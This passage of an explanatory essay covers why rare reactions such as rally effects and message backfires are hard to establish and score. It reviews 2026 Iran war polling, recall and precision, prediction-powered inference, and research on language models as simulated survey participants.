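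Both explanations therefore predict that the opposition's voters will shift towards the leader in a big rally, so the 56-point rise among Democrats in 2001 is consistent with both. A better test is to compare similar threats that drew different responses. Brody pointed out that Johnson's approval fell after North Korea captured the American ship *Pueblo* in 1968, whereas Gerald Ford's rose after Cambodian forces seized the *Mayaguez* in 1975. He argued that both presidents should have gained if rallies were a patriotic reflex.

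Hetherington and Nelson reply that the two cases were not really alike, because Ford sent marines to rescue the *Mayaguez* and Johnson left the *Pueblo* in captivity. They also suspect that Brody has cause and effect backwards, since politicians may fall silent because they see that voters have rallied. When Iranians took American diplomats hostage in 1979, the Republican presidential candidate John Connally criticised Jimmy Carter the next day. The public reaction was so hostile that Connally reversed himself and called on Americans to rally behind the president.

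They argue that patriotism explains how rallies begin and opinion leadership explains how long they last. Through 2002, most leading Democrats supported Bush on terrorism while attacking him on the economy and energy. His approval among Democratic voters fell from 84% to 45% by October, still well above its level before the rally. Murray reports that recent scholarship also treats the two explanations as compatible.

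### The 2026 strikes on Iran

On 28 February 2026, the United States and Israel began a full-scale air war against Iran and killed its Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei. This was the kind of event that had most reliably produced rallies in the past.

Low approval months later would not rule out a rally, because one could have come and gone within weeks. *The myth of rally round the flag* (Cassier, 2026) cites a May poll in which 90% of Democrats and 62% of independents disapproved of Donald Trump's handling of the war, but that poll came too late to show whether there was a rally in early March. Gallup can't fill the gap. Seventeen days before the strikes, Axios' *Gallup's presidential approval ratings poll is ending after eight decades* (2026) reported that Gallup had decided to stop tracking presidential approval.

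Other pollsters did ask about Trump's overall performance shortly before and after the war began. The Jerusalem Post reported the Reuters/Ipsos figures, and Political Wire's *Poll Finds No Rally Effect After Iran Strikes* (2026) reported Morning Consult's. YouGov polled a week before the war (YouGov, 2026) and again two weeks into it (YouGov, 2026). *War with No Rally-Round-the-Flag* (Ramsay and Gallagher, 2026), a review of American polling on the war, gives the *New York Times* average.

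| Poll or average | Approval before | Approval after |
|---|---|---|
| Reuters/Ipsos | 40% (18–23 February) | 39% (28 February–1 March) |
| Morning Consult | 44% (before the strikes) | 44% (by 1 March) |
| Economist/YouGov | 39% (20–23 February) | 37% (13–16 March) |
| *New York Times* average | 41% (just before the strikes) | 39% (7 April) |

None of the four shows a rise. The earliest polls may have been taken too soon to measure a full reaction, but most of the 2001 jump appeared within four days. These polls could all have missed a rally only if it started after the first weekend and disappeared by the middle of March.

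Average approval stayed flat, and no single party rallied either. Ipsos (2026) found that 5% of Democrats, 29% of independents and 82% of Republicans approved of Trump on the first weekend of the war. Even if no Democrats had approved of him beforehand, Democratic approval could have risen by only about five points, give or take sampling error, whereas it rose by 56 points in 2001.

For the other two groups the comparison is rougher, because the pre-war figures come from different pollsters. YouGov found 25% of independents approving in late February, four points below the Ipsos figure, but sampling error or differences in method could easily explain a gap of that size. YouGov reported in mid-March that Trump was losing independents over Iran. PRRI's *New Poll* (2026) found that 81% of Republicans had a favourable view of Trump in mid-February. Favourability isn't quite the same as job approval,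 but there is no sign of a surge.

Miller (2026) argued in *The Rally Around The Flag Effect Has President Trump's Approval Rising* on 10 March that the strikes were lifting Trump's ratings. But the period Miller examined began with Trump's State of the Union address on 24 February, four days before the war, so even a real rise could have come from the speech.

Rising support for the war itself is easy to misread as a rally, even when disapproval is rising faster. On the first weekend, Ipsos found 27% approving of the strikes, 43% disapproving and 29% unsure. Later in March, L'Orient Today reported 35% approving and 61% disapproving. Approval had risen by eight points and disapproval by 18, though differences in how the surveys treated undecided people may account for part of both changes.

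Trump's earlier strikes on Iranian nuclear sites, in June 2025, seem to have divided the parties further. A YouGov poll was under way when he announced them. Republican approval of his handling of the conflict was 57% among people interviewed before the bombing and 82% among those interviewed afterwards. Among Democrats, 56% opposed bombing Iran beforehand and 74% disapproved afterwards. Democrats were asked different questions before and after the bombing, and people who answer a survey early may differ from those who answer late. Still, the pattern resembles polarisation backlash more than a rally, and Trump's net approval in that poll was the lowest of his second term up to then.

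Of the two explanations, opinion leadership fits the 2026 case better. If patriotism were enough, a war this large should have lifted Trump's approval, at least briefly. Leading Democrats did not back him or stay silent. According to Ramsay and Gallagher, they focused on demanding that Trump get Congress's approval for further military action, a position with broad public support. In a Quinnipiac poll from the second week of the war, 59% said that Trump should have got approval from Congress before attacking.

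The Gulf War is a useful comparison because Iraq had not attacked the United States either. Most Democrats in Congress voted against authorising that war, but once it began both chambers voted almost unanimously to support the president and the troops. Bush's approval rating rose 18 points. The comparison is not conclusive, because Bush also had a United Nations resolution, months to prepare the public and an enemy that had just invaded its neighbour.

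The 2026 evidence supports Brody's prediction better than it supports his mechanism. Ramsay and Gallagher describe the Democrats' criticism as narrow, with no alternative to military action and no plan for ending the war. On the first weekend, most Americans had heard only a little about the strikes, but 74% of Democrats already disapproved of them. These voters probably needed no new cue from their leaders, since 95% of them disapproved of Trump's performance anyway.

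The Iran polls are also consistent with a narrower version of the patriotism explanation, in which people rally only when they feel that the nation is in danger. This war may not have met that condition, because 59% told Quinnipiac that Iran had posed no imminent military threat. An attack on American soil might still produce a large rally, even for a president whom the other party dislikes this much, but we can't tell from these polls.

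### Why rallies are harder to establish than backfires

Researchers who doubt that a message backfires can repeat the experiment with several thousand people, but they cannot repeat the Gulf War to check a rally effect. Large wars and attacks are rare, and each differs from the others in many ways, including the enemy, the president, the economy and the state of the parties. With so few cases, it is hard to say which of these differences mattered.

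There is also no control group, because the whole country lives through the crisis at once. Ramsay and Gallagher note that Trump's tariffs and his use of lethal force against protesters were also unpopular in this period, so they can't isolate the war's effect on his overall rating. The strikes could have raised it by two points while something else lowered it by two. Natural experiments help by comparing groups formed by chance, such as people interviewed just before and just after an unexpected event. These comparisons work best over a few days, and they can't separate the effect of the event from that of the speeches and news coverage that come with it.

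Ordinary rallies are also small compared with the error in polls. The difference between two polls of 1,000 people each has a margin of error of about four points, larger than any of the averages in Murray's review. The 2026 polls therefore rule out a rally like the one in 1991, but not a rise of a point or two.

The measured size of even a large rally can depend on which polls are compared. Moore puts the rise for George H. W. Bush at 18 points by comparing polls from just before and just after the Gulf War began. The rise is 31 points if measured from a poll at the start of January 1991 to the peak after victory. For Carter after the hostage crisis began, Moore's table shows a rise of 13 points, while Ramsay and Gallagher report 26.

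Finally, the best-known rallies overstate the usual effect of a crisis, because they became famous for being large. Suppose that 100 crises change approval by one point on average, with a standard deviation of five points. The five biggest rises would average about 11 points, and a historian who studied only those five would wrongly conclude that crises reliably make presidents popular. Gallup's list of 16 has this problem because it excludes every event that moved approval by less than ten points.

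For an ordinary international crisis, a sensible starting forecast is that the American president's approval will change by zero to four points, and a fall is quite possible. A large rally is much more likely after a full-scale war or a mass attack at home, though it is not guaranteed, as the Iran war showed. Any test of whether language models can predict rallies should include many crises that produced none, because a model that always predicted a rally would get 1991 and 2001 right.

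## How to score forecasts of rare reactions

Predicting that every message will work is like always predicting a rally. Because backfires are rare, this forecast looks accurate on almost any list of messages.

### Accuracy, recall and precision

Suppose researchers test 200 messages and 10 backfire. This 5% rate is the top of the range estimated earlier for ordinary informative messages. One forecaster predicted that all 200 would work as intended. Another predicted 16 backfires and was right about six of them.

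| | Predicts that every message works | Predicts 16 backfires |
|---|---|---|
| Backfires caught | 0 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| False alarms | 0 | 10 |
| Sign accuracy | 95% | 93% |
| Recall on backfires | 0% | 60% |
| Precision on backfires | undefined | 37.5% |

*Sign accuracy* is the share of effects whose direction a forecast gets right. The first forecaster found none of the 10 real backfires but still scores higher on this measure, because it made only 10 mistakes while the second made 14 (10 false alarms and 4 missed backfires). *Recall* is the share of real backfires that a forecaster predicted, which is 6 of 10 for the second forecaster. *Precision* is the share of predicted backfires that were real, which is 6 of 16 for the second forecaster.

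With a precision of 37.5%, six of the 16 flagged messages backfire, whereas 16 messages picked at random would include fewer than one backfire on average. A health ministry could run experiments on only the flagged messages, instead of all 200, and still catch six of the ten backfires. Compared with the first forecaster, the second misses six fewer backfires and raises ten more false alarms, so the ministry should prefer the second if it considers a missed backfire more than about 1.7 times as bad as a false alarm. A missed backfire is probably much worse than that, since it might turn people against vaccination, while a false alarm might only lead to one extra survey.

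Precision also depends on how common backfires are. A forecaster with the same recall and rate of false alarms would have a precision of 19% if 2% of messages backfired, and 74% if 20% did. A test set that researchers have filled with well-known backfires will therefore make a model look more precise than it would be in ordinary use.

Weather forecasters ran into this problem in the 19th century. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) describes how J. P. Finley reported in 1884 that more than 95% of his tornado forecasts for the central and eastern United States had been correct. A critic pointed out that he would have scored higher by never forecasting a tornado.

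Meteorologists now also use scores that give zero to anyone who always makes the same forecast. One is recall minus the share of non-events that set off a false alarm. *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a page from the Australian weather research centre CAWCR, puts Finley's score at 0.52. Of the two forecasters above, the first would score zero and the second 0.55. But when events are rare, false alarms barely lower this score. If the second forecaster raised 20 false alarms instead of 10, the score would fall only to 0.49, while precision would fall from 37.5% to 23%. It is safer to report recall and precision separately.

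A simulation can agree with human data in most tests and still miss every significant difference. In *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o play the participants in three foreign-policy experiments. They then tested 108 times whether a treatment's effect depended on a participant's trait. The simulation and the human data agreed in 84.3% of the tests, but in all of those tests neither showed a significant difference. The human data contained six significant differences, and the simulation found none of them and reported 11 others. Always predicting "no difference" would have scored 94%. However, 108 tests at the usual threshold produce five or six significant results by chance, so the human differences may not have been real.

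### Rescaling, cancellation and noise

Simulations tend to exaggerate how much people respond, so an obvious remedy is to scale down every forecast. Here is an invented example with five messages.

| Message | Forecast | Forecast, halved | Real effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +10 | +5 | +5 |
| B | +8 | +4 | +4 |
| C | +6 | +3 | +3 |
| D | +4 | +2 | +2 |
| E | +2 | +1 | −3 |

Halving the forecasts cuts the average error from 3.8 points to 0.8. The forecast for message E still has the wrong sign, because multiplying by a positive constant never changes a number's sign. The correlation between forecasts and real effects stays at 0.91. A model could therefore have a high correlation, and small errors after rescaling, without ever predicting a backfire.

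The original forecasts are still of some use, since message E had the lowest one. A ministry that investigated every message with a forecast below +3 would have caught it. But the ministry would have to choose that cut-off using human results for other messages, because a cut-off chosen after seeing these five results would be fitted to them.

Scoring only the average would also miss movements that cancel out. If one party moves up four points and another of equal size moves down four, the average change is zero, and a forecast that swaps the two parties still gets it exactly right. To catch such errors, researchers have to score each party separately, along with the *party interaction*, the difference between the two effects (here eight points). With two parties of equal size, the standard error of the interaction is twice that of the average effect, so measuring the interaction as precisely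 as the average takes four times as many people.

The false backfires that small experiments produce also distort the scores. If a message truly raises support by one point and the standard error is 3.1 points (roughly 130 people in each group, if answers have a standard deviation of 25 points), the estimate will be negative about 37% of the time. To bring that below 5%, the experiment would need about 3,400 people in each group.

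This noise can make an excellent forecaster look bad. Suppose 190 of the 200 messages truly raise support by three points and 10 truly lower it by three. With a standard error of 3.1, about 40 of the 200 experiments will show a negative effect, but only about eight of those will be real backfires. A forecaster who names exactly the 10 real backfires would appear to have a recall of 21%.

Counting only statistically significant backfires removes nearly all the false ones, but also more than eight of the ten real ones. No scoring rule can make up for experiments this small, but researchers can pool repeated experiments on the same message, or report how well a perfect forecaster would have scored given the noise.

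Real trials can be too noisy to distinguish a good forecast from a useless one. In *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions*, Batistoni, Beretta and colleagues (2026) compared forecasts with the results of two field trials that encouraged COVID-19 vaccination. In the Swedish trial, they scored forecasts for five treatments using data from 4,972 people. Models fine-tuned on a separate pilot sample had typical errors of 2.3 to 3.0 percentage points, while predicting no effect for any treatment gave an error of 2.3 points. Sampling noise alone could have produced an error of up to 3.5 points, so the comparison couldn't show whether the models had learned anything about the treatments.

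The pilot for the second trial, in rural Ghana, could easily have led people to conclude wrongly that larger cash payments backfire. In the pilot villages, a larger cash payment seemed to lower vaccination by 6.9 points. In the villages the researchers had held back for testing, it raised vaccination by an estimated 11.2 points. The pilot had only 10 or 11 villages for each treatment, and people in the same village tended to make the same choice, so chance differences between villages obscured the effect.

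### Correcting simulated answers with real ones

Researchers can combine a simulation that may be wrong with a small, noisy human sample. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) sets out a general way to do this, building on older methods from survey statistics. *The Mixed Subjects Design* (Broska, Howes and van Loon, 2025) applies this to language models, treating human participants as the gold standard and the model's answers as possibly informative extra data.

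The method needs three averages:

- *S*, the average simulated answer across a large sample of profiles
- *s*, the average simulated answer for the people in the small human sample
- *Y*, the average real answer from those same people

The difference *s* − *Y* estimates how far the model is off, and the researcher subtracts it from the large simulated average:

corrected average = *S* − (*s* − *Y*)

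In an experiment, the researcher does this separately for people who received the message and people who did not, then subtracts one corrected average from the other. In this invented example, the ministry surveys 100 people in each group and simulates 10,000 profiles.

| | Message | No message | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| *S*: simulated, 10,000 profiles | 64 | 60 | +4 |
| *s*: simulated, human participants only | 65 | 59 | +6 |
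| *Y*: real answers | 59 | 60 | −1 |
| Corrected: *S* − (*s* − *Y*) | 58 | 61 | −3 |

The simulation alone predicts a four-point rise, the real answers alone show a one-point fall, and the corrected estimate is a three-point fall. Judging by their profiles, the people who happened to receive the message were already slightly more favourable than average, and those who did not were slightly less favourable. The correction removes this two-point difference, which is why the corrected estimate is lower than the real answers alone suggest. A model can therefore help researchers detect a backfire even if it never predicts one.

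Poor predictions do not bias the result if the human participants are a random sample from the same population as the 10,000 profiles, because *S* and *s* are then equal on average over repeated samples, whatever the model predicts. If the model predicts 90 for everyone, for example, *S* and *s* are both 90 and cancel, so the corrected average is the human average.

However, poor predictions can make the estimate less precise. The variance of the corrected average is the variance of the model's errors in predicting individual answers, divided by the number of people surveyed, plus a small term for the simulated sample. Suppose real answers have a standard deviation of 25 points and simulated answers 15. With 100 people, the uncorrected human average has a standard error of 2.5. If simulated and real answers have a correlation of 0.6, the correction reduces this to 2.0. If they are uncorrelated,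 the correction increases it to 2.9, because it adds the model's random variation to the variation among people.

Later versions of the method, starting with *PPI++* (2023), therefore give the simulation a weight, λ:

corrected average = *Y* + λ(*S* − *s*)

Setting λ = 1 gives the basic estimator, and setting λ = 0 leaves out the model's answers. In the example, λ = 0.5 would give an effect of −2. Researchers choose λ from the data, and it is larger when the model's answers track people's real answers more closely. With a very large simulated sample, the best λ multiplies the variance by 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between simulated and real answers. Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata (2026) proved in *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research* that rescaling or shifting the predictions beforehand doesn't improve the estimate further in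 large samples, because the weight already adjusts for both.

Researchers have to estimate the weight from the same few human answers they use to estimate the average. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, showed that with normally distributed data and *n* human answers, the correlation must exceed 1/√(*n* − 2) before the weighted version beats the human average. That is 0.10 for 100 people and 0.24 for 20. Using the same answers twice also introduces a small bias. Researchers can avoid it by splitting the sample and choosing the weight for each half from the other half, though the correlation then has to be somewhat higher.

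van Loon and Kanopka (2026), in *Introduction to Mixed-Subjects Designs with the mixedsubjects Package*, demonstrate their software for such experiments on invented data from 200 people and 1,000 simulated ones. The basic correction reduces the standard error of the treatment effect from 0.133 to 0.107. A version that asks the model how each person would answer both with and without the message reduces it to about 0.098. However, the invented predictions have correlations of roughly 0.64 and 0.77 with the true answers, which is optimistic.

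Gains with real data have been much smaller. Hullman and colleagues report that when Broska and colleagues added 100,000 simulated decisions to 10,000 human ones, the combined data were equivalent to at most 11,275 human decisions. This gain implies a correlation of about 0.35 between simulated and human decisions. In the Swedish vaccination trial, the best gain was 15%, and an ordinary regression on four questions about vaccine attitudes did nearly as well. When Zhu and colleagues used a quarter of the human data from their individual experiments, the average error was 0.086 with the human data alone, 0.085 with a weighted correction and 0.100 with a full correction.

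The guarantee against bias depends on several assumptions. The researcher must assign the message at random, and must use the same model and prompt for the human participants as for the extra profiles. The model must not have been trained on the human answers used for the correction, because its errors on those people would look too small. The human sample must also represent the population, or the researcher must know how to reweight it. Zhu and colleagues repeatedly drew samples that over-represented certain kinds of people. Adding the simulated answers to these samples reduced the error in only 41% of 120,000 draws and increased it on average.

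### Why a match on past studies is not enough

Prediction-powered inference needs responses from people who have seen the message, so it can make an experiment cheaper but cannot replace it. Many researchers want to skip the experiment. They show that a model reproduces some earlier human results, then use it on new questions without collecting human answers. Hullman and colleagues call this "validate-then-simulate" and argue that it cannot rule out systematic errors in the new results.

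A small test sample may contain no rare reactions. Suppose 10 of 200 messages backfire, and a team checks a model on 20 of the 200, chosen at random, before relying on it for the other 180. There is a 34% chance that none of the 20 backfired. In that case, a model that always predicts success would score 20 out of 20 and then miss all 10 backfires.

Small errors can also seriously distort results if they differ between groups. If a model slightly overestimates one party's donations to a cause and slightly underestimates the other's, its average error could be zero even though its estimate of the gap between the parties is wrong. Hullman and colleagues cite a demonstration in which a model labelled data with 90% accuracy. When researchers used those labels in a regression as if humans had assigned them, the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

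Checking that simulated answers look realistic does not solve this. Li and Ji found that realism was a poor guide to treatment effects in their climate experiment and in two others with 20,785 people. Batistoni and colleagues recommend validating simulated participants on the effect they are meant to forecast, and comparing their forecasts with simple alternatives such as predicting no effect.

A ministry can judge a model's forecast for an untested message only by the model's record on earlier messages, and that record has to include many real backfires. If the record contains ten backfires and the model predicted six of them, the 95% confidence interval for its true recall runs from 26% to 88%. Narrowing that to about ten points either way would take roughly 90 backfires. If 5% of messages backfire, researchers would need to test about 1,800 messages to find that many.

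## Model forecasts across large archives of past experiments

The largest tests of models as forecasters pool hundreds of treatment effects from past experiments on people. They show how well models predict effects in general. They were not designed to measure what share of actual backfires models predict, but some of the detailed results are relevant to such exceptions.

### Seventy American survey experiments

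Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues published the best-known test in *Nature* in July 2026. They gathered 70 survey experiments on nationally representative samples of Americans, with 469 treatment effects and 119,330 participants. The original researchers had preregistered all 70 experiments, recording their plans in advance, which makes it harder to hide comparisons that did not work out.

The forecasts came from silicon sampling, with GPT-4 answering as a representative range of Americans in each condition of an experiment.

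*Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, a 2024 working paper by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, provides some of the most useful details. The two versions cover slightly different data, so their figures are not interchangeable.

| | 2024 working paper | *Nature*, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Survey experiments | 70 | 70 |
| Treatment effects in them | 476 | 469 |
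| Participants | 105,165 | 119,330 |
| Megastudies | 9 | 15 |
| Treatment effects in megastudies | 346 | 606 |

In the working paper, the predicted and real effects correlated at 0.85, so the forecasts, once rescaled, accounted for about 72% of the variation in the measured effects. The correlation was 0.90 for unpublished studies that could not have been in GPT-4's training data. The *Nature* version also found strong correlations, both overall and for unpublished studies. Prominent open-weight models, which anyone can download, also did well.

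GPT-4 was about as accurate as pooled human forecasts, which average many people's guesses and usually beat a single person's. According to Bickley, combining the model's forecasts with the human ones worked better than using either alone. This suggests that the model and the people made partly different mistakes, but combining their forecasts would not help predict a backfire that neither expected.

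GPT-4's most consistent error was predicting effects about twice as large as the real ones. A message that it predicted would raise support by six points would typically have raised it by three.

The team also used its archives to try out practical applications, including choosing which interventions to test and identifying published effects that need replication. The second application could help identify doubtful backfires. If a small experiment reports a backfire but the model predicts a clear rise, the experiment is worth repeating with more people. The disagreement doesn't show whether the experiment or the model is wrong, because a model that tends to predict that messages will work will disagree with both real and false backfires.

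### Why 90% sign accuracy is not recall on backfires

In the 2024 working paper, when human participants' responses differed significantly between two conditions of an experiment, GPT-4 predicted the direction of the difference correctly 90% of the time, well above the roughly 50% expected from guessing.

However, the researchers did not code the contrasts by what each message was meant to do. Many experiments compare several messages, and the direction of a contrast between two of them shows which one worked better, not whether either backfired. Imagine that the health ministry tests its stern message alongside a supportive one, with these invented results:

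| | Real average | Simulated average |
|---|---|---|
| No message | 60 | 60 |
| Supportive message | 66 | 70 |
| Stern message | 57 | 64 |

The simulation correctly predicts that the supportive message will beat both no message and the stern one, and wrongly predicts that the stern message will beat no message. Its sign accuracy is two out of three, but its recall on backfires is zero because the only backfire is the contrast it got wrong.

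The same could be true of the whole archive. GPT-4 got 10% of the significant contrasts wrong, so if fewer than 10% were backfires, it could have missed all of them or caught most of them. To find out, someone would have to record which way each message in the 70 experiments was meant to shift responses, then score only the contrasts with an untreated group.

Scoring only significant contrasts also makes the task easier, because significant effects tend to be larger and a forecaster is less likely to get the direction of a large effect wrong. But a ministry has to decide whether to use a message before it knows if the effect will be large enough to detect.

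### Differences between the parties

Bickley notes that GPT-4's forecasts were broadly accurate across demographic groups, though somewhat more accurate for white and Republican samples. This is limited evidence that the model can predict polarisation. Coppock's work on parallel persuasion suggests that a message will move both parties in the same direction by similar amounts. If a message moves each party by four points, a model could correctly forecast four points for both without any information about how the parties differ.

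The party interaction is a better test. In the working paper, Hewitt and colleagues found a raw correlation of −0.03 between the predicted and measured party interactions, which is effectively no relationship.

GPT-4 may still have some ability to predict how effects differ by party. Few effects in the archive did, so there was little to predict, and the measurements were noisy. If the true party differences had a standard deviation of one point, for example, and the experiments measured them with a standard error of four points, even a perfect forecaster's predictions would have a correlation of only 0.24 with the measured values.

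After a correction for noise, the working paper's correlation changes from negative to positive, at 0.41. The textbook correction can't change the sign, because it only divides the raw correlation by a number between 0 and 1. The 0.41 must come from a more elaborate statistical model, and it depends on that model's assumptions. GPT-4 may have had a moderate ability to predict which messages divide the parties, or it may have had no such ability.

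Other work also suggests that differences between groups are harder to predict than overall effects. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (Hoq and Weninger, 2026) cites a large replication effort in which GPT-4 reproduced 73% to 81% of the main effects in published psychology experiments but only 46% to 63% of the interactions. GPT-4 also produced significant results where the original studies had found none. A model with these errors will sometimes miss real polarisation and sometimes predict polarisation that does not occur.

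### Megastudies are harder

The team's second archive contains 15 megastudies, with 606 effects. The correlations there were lower than in the 70 survey experiments but similar to those of pooled expert forecasters, which is weak evidence of accuracy if the experts were not very accurate either. In the nine megastudies of the 2024 version, the model predicted the direction of effects correctly 79% of the time for those run as surveys and 64% for those run in the field. The field figure is closer to the 50% expected from guessing than to the 90% in the main archive.

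One likely reason is that a model can score well on a varied archive through general knowledge of which kinds of experiment produce large effects. For example, two messages on one topic might raise support by 10 and 12 points, and two on another topic by 0 and 2. If a model predicted 12 and 10 for the first pair, and 2 and 0 for the second, its predictions would have a correlation of 0.92 with the real effects. But it would rank the messages wrongly in both pairs, so a campaign that relied on it would choose the weaker message each time.

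All the treatments in a megastudy aim at the same outcome, so a model can't rely on some topics being easier to shift than others. It has to distinguish between rival messages, which is also what the ministry needs. Field megastudies are harder still to predict because they measure what people do in ordinary life rather than what they answer on a screen just after reading something.

### Field experiments in economics

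*Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) tested direct forecasts on 276 field experiments from leading economics journals, covering topics such as labour-market discrimination, school incentives and health insurance. One model prepared the questions and another answered them, to limit the risk of leaking results.

Claude 3 Opus extracted each experiment's set-up and a total of 1,261 conclusions. For every conclusion, it wrote two false alternatives, one reversing the direction and one denying any relationship. If the true conclusion was that housing vouchers reduced employment, for example, the alternatives were that vouchers increased it and that the two were unrelated. A GPT model then read the set-up and chose among the three options. The researchers asked each question 20 times and calculated the share of correct answers.

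GPT-4o was right 78% of the time when it first identified the factors that should decide the question, and 75% when it answered directly. The older GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 68% and 61%. The 33% expected from random guessing is probably too low a baseline, because journals mostly publish findings that have a direction. A model that always ruled out "no relationship" could get close to 50% by guessing between the other two answers.

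GPT-4o was most accurate on papers from 2024, after its training cutoff of October 2023, which suggests that its accuracy didn't depend on having trained on the results. But economists often circulate results for years before a journal publishes them, so its training data may still have included some of the findings.

Accuracy was close to 100% on 71% of the conclusions and close to 0% on another 18%. The model's errors were therefore mostly consistent, so a ministry that asked 20 times whether its message would work and got "yes" every time would have learned little about whether the model was right. It is also unclear how many of the 18% were backfires, because Chen and colleagues classified conclusions by topic and tone, not by whether the intervention had the opposite of its intended effect.

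They conclude that models struggle with ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas, but their regressions support this only weakly. No topic on its own was significantly related to accuracy. In several versions of the test, the models did better on findings about ethnicity when their tone was positive. With GPT-4o and step-by-step reasoning, the most accurate combination, no pattern involving ethnicity, norms or ethical dilemmas was significant, and topic and tone together explained less than 2% of the variation in accuracy. Content filters also blocked the labelling of 306 conclusions, possibly including some of the most sensitive ones.

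If models do lean towards positive findings about ethnic minorities, they would tend to miss programmes that harm the minority they were supposed to help. This would be a serious weakness in forecasting backfires, but confirming it would require a test designed for the purpose.

### Why some simulations exaggerate and others shrink effects

GPT-4 overestimated the effects in the 70 survey experiments by a factor of about two. Spotify's *When Can LLMs Replace Humans in A/B Tests?* (2026) found that GPT-4o-mini underestimated effects instead. The researchers used an archive of thousands of A/B tests in which the website Upworthy showed different headlines to randomly chosen groups of readers. They asked the model to predict how often a typical user would click on each headline, and the predicted effect was 39% of the real one.

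The two models did different tasks. In the *Nature* study, GPT-4 answered as people who had just read a message. It had only a persona, the message and the question to go on, whereas real participants skim, get distracted and think about other things. That probably explains much of the exaggeration, though nobody has isolated this effect. GPT-4o-mini estimated a click rate. A forecaster who can't tell which of two headlines will do better should give them similar rates, which makes the predicted difference smaller than the real one.

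The estimated size of an effect can also be wrong if the model's answers are on a different scale from people's. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren, 2026), the technical paper behind Spotify's analysis, shows this with simulated data. The true human effect was 0.30, but the raw model effect averaged 0.75 because the two sets of outcomes were on different scales. A different scale could just as easily have made the raw effect too small.

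Different models can err in opposite directions even when everything else stays the same. Hoq and Weninger used an experiment in which 522 people rated the accuracy of political headlines from 0 to 10. Some also saw a credibility label, supposedly assigned by an AI system, that ranged from "inaccurate" to "accurate". Three models then answered as each participant, using identical prompts. The table shows how much of the variation in ratings the labels explained, and how much depended on the participant's politics.

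| | Explained by labels | Explained by labels working differently across political groups |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.2% | negligible |
| Gemma 2 (9 billion parameters) | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) | 16.8% | 1.1% |

GPT-5.2's effect was close to the human one, Gemma's was smaller and Llama's was much larger. These percentages exaggerate the gaps because they are based on squared differences. Llama's percentage is 56 times the human one, but if the groups were equal in size, its average shift was about eight times as large, at about 0.90 standard deviations compared with 0.11 among people.

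Standardised effects also depend on how varied the answers are. If a label raises ratings by half a point, the effect is 0.2 standard deviations when the standard deviation is 2.5 points, but 1 when it is 0.5 points. Simulated participants often give less varied answers than real ones, so a simulated effect can be correct in points but look exaggerated in standard deviations. Comparing two studies of exaggeration therefore requires checking which units they use.

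The last column matters more for polarisation. The human participants' politics made a small difference to how they responded to the labels. GPT-5.2 predicted almost none of that difference, while the two small models overstated it. So the model that came closest on the overall effect was not a reliable guide to how far the groups would diverge.

Random variation in a model's answers can cause another kind of shrinkage. It does not bias a simple comparison of averages, because it cancels out over many answers. The problem comes when researchers use past data to fit a line that translates simulated answers into human ones, a step known as calibration. The noise makes simulated answers look like a weaker guide to human answers than they are, so the fitted line is too flat. Persson and colleagues show that, under some simplifying assumptions, the estimated effect is then the true effect multiplied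 by

R = V / (V + σ²/K)

Here *V* is how much the model's typical answer varies among people with the same recorded traits, σ² is how much its answers vary when the same prompt is repeated, and *K* is the number of repeated answers averaged for each person. If *V* is 1 and σ² is 4, a single answer per person gives R = 0.2, so a five-point effect would appear as one point. Averaging ten answers raises R to 0.71. In one deliberately noisy simulation, a true effect of 0.30 appeared as about 0.02 with one answer per person and about 0.28 with 200.

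### Calibration and training on past experiments

Calibration worked on the Upworthy tests, but only with flexible methods. Spotify fitted each method on some experiments and checked it on others. The estimate from a straight-line fit was 3.8 standard errors away from the human effect, while the estimates from two machine-learning methods, random forests and gradient-boosted trees, were within sampling error of it.

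This success depends on two assumptions, both doubtful for unusual messages. The first, called *surrogacy*, is that the model's prediction captures everything about the message that affects people's responses. Suppose a model predicts average support of 64 after either the stern message or the supportive one, while real people average 57 and 66. Calibration translates equal predictions into equal human answers, so it will give both messages the same effect and miss the nine-point difference.

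The other assumption, *comparability*, is that predictions relate to human responses in the same way for new messages as for old ones. A ministry that has tested only polite messages has no data on whether this holds for a stern one. Persson and colleagues derive a limit on how wrong the estimated effect could be if the new data only partly overlap with the old:

largest possible error = 2*B*(*D*₀ + *D*₁)

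*B* is the largest value the outcome can take, ignoring its sign. *D*₀ and *D*₁ measure the mismatch between new and old data in the untreated and treated groups, from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for no overlap. On a 100-point scale from −50 to 50, a mismatch of 0.1 in each group allows an error of up to 20 points. Most messages shift opinion by only a few points, so this limit could rule out a backfire only if the new data were almost identical to the old.

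Headlines are also an unusually favourable case for forecasting. They are short texts that differ only in wording, the outcome is a click, and models' training data includes a great deal about what makes people click. Few ministries have thousands of past experiments of a single type to calibrate on, and those that do would need to recalibrate whenever the provider updated the model.

A more ambitious approach is fine-tuning, which means training a model further on examples of the task. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) built SocSci210, a dataset of 2.9 million responses from 400,491 participants in 210 openly available experiments. Their best fine-tuned model matched the distribution of human answers 36% better on studies that were entirely absent from its training.

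That is progress on the problem of simulated people all answering alike. But as Li and Ji found with climate messages, matching people's answers better does not guarantee a better estimate of how a message changes those answers. Fine-tuning may also teach a model little about backfire if the training data contain few real cases, and some apparent cases will be due to chance.

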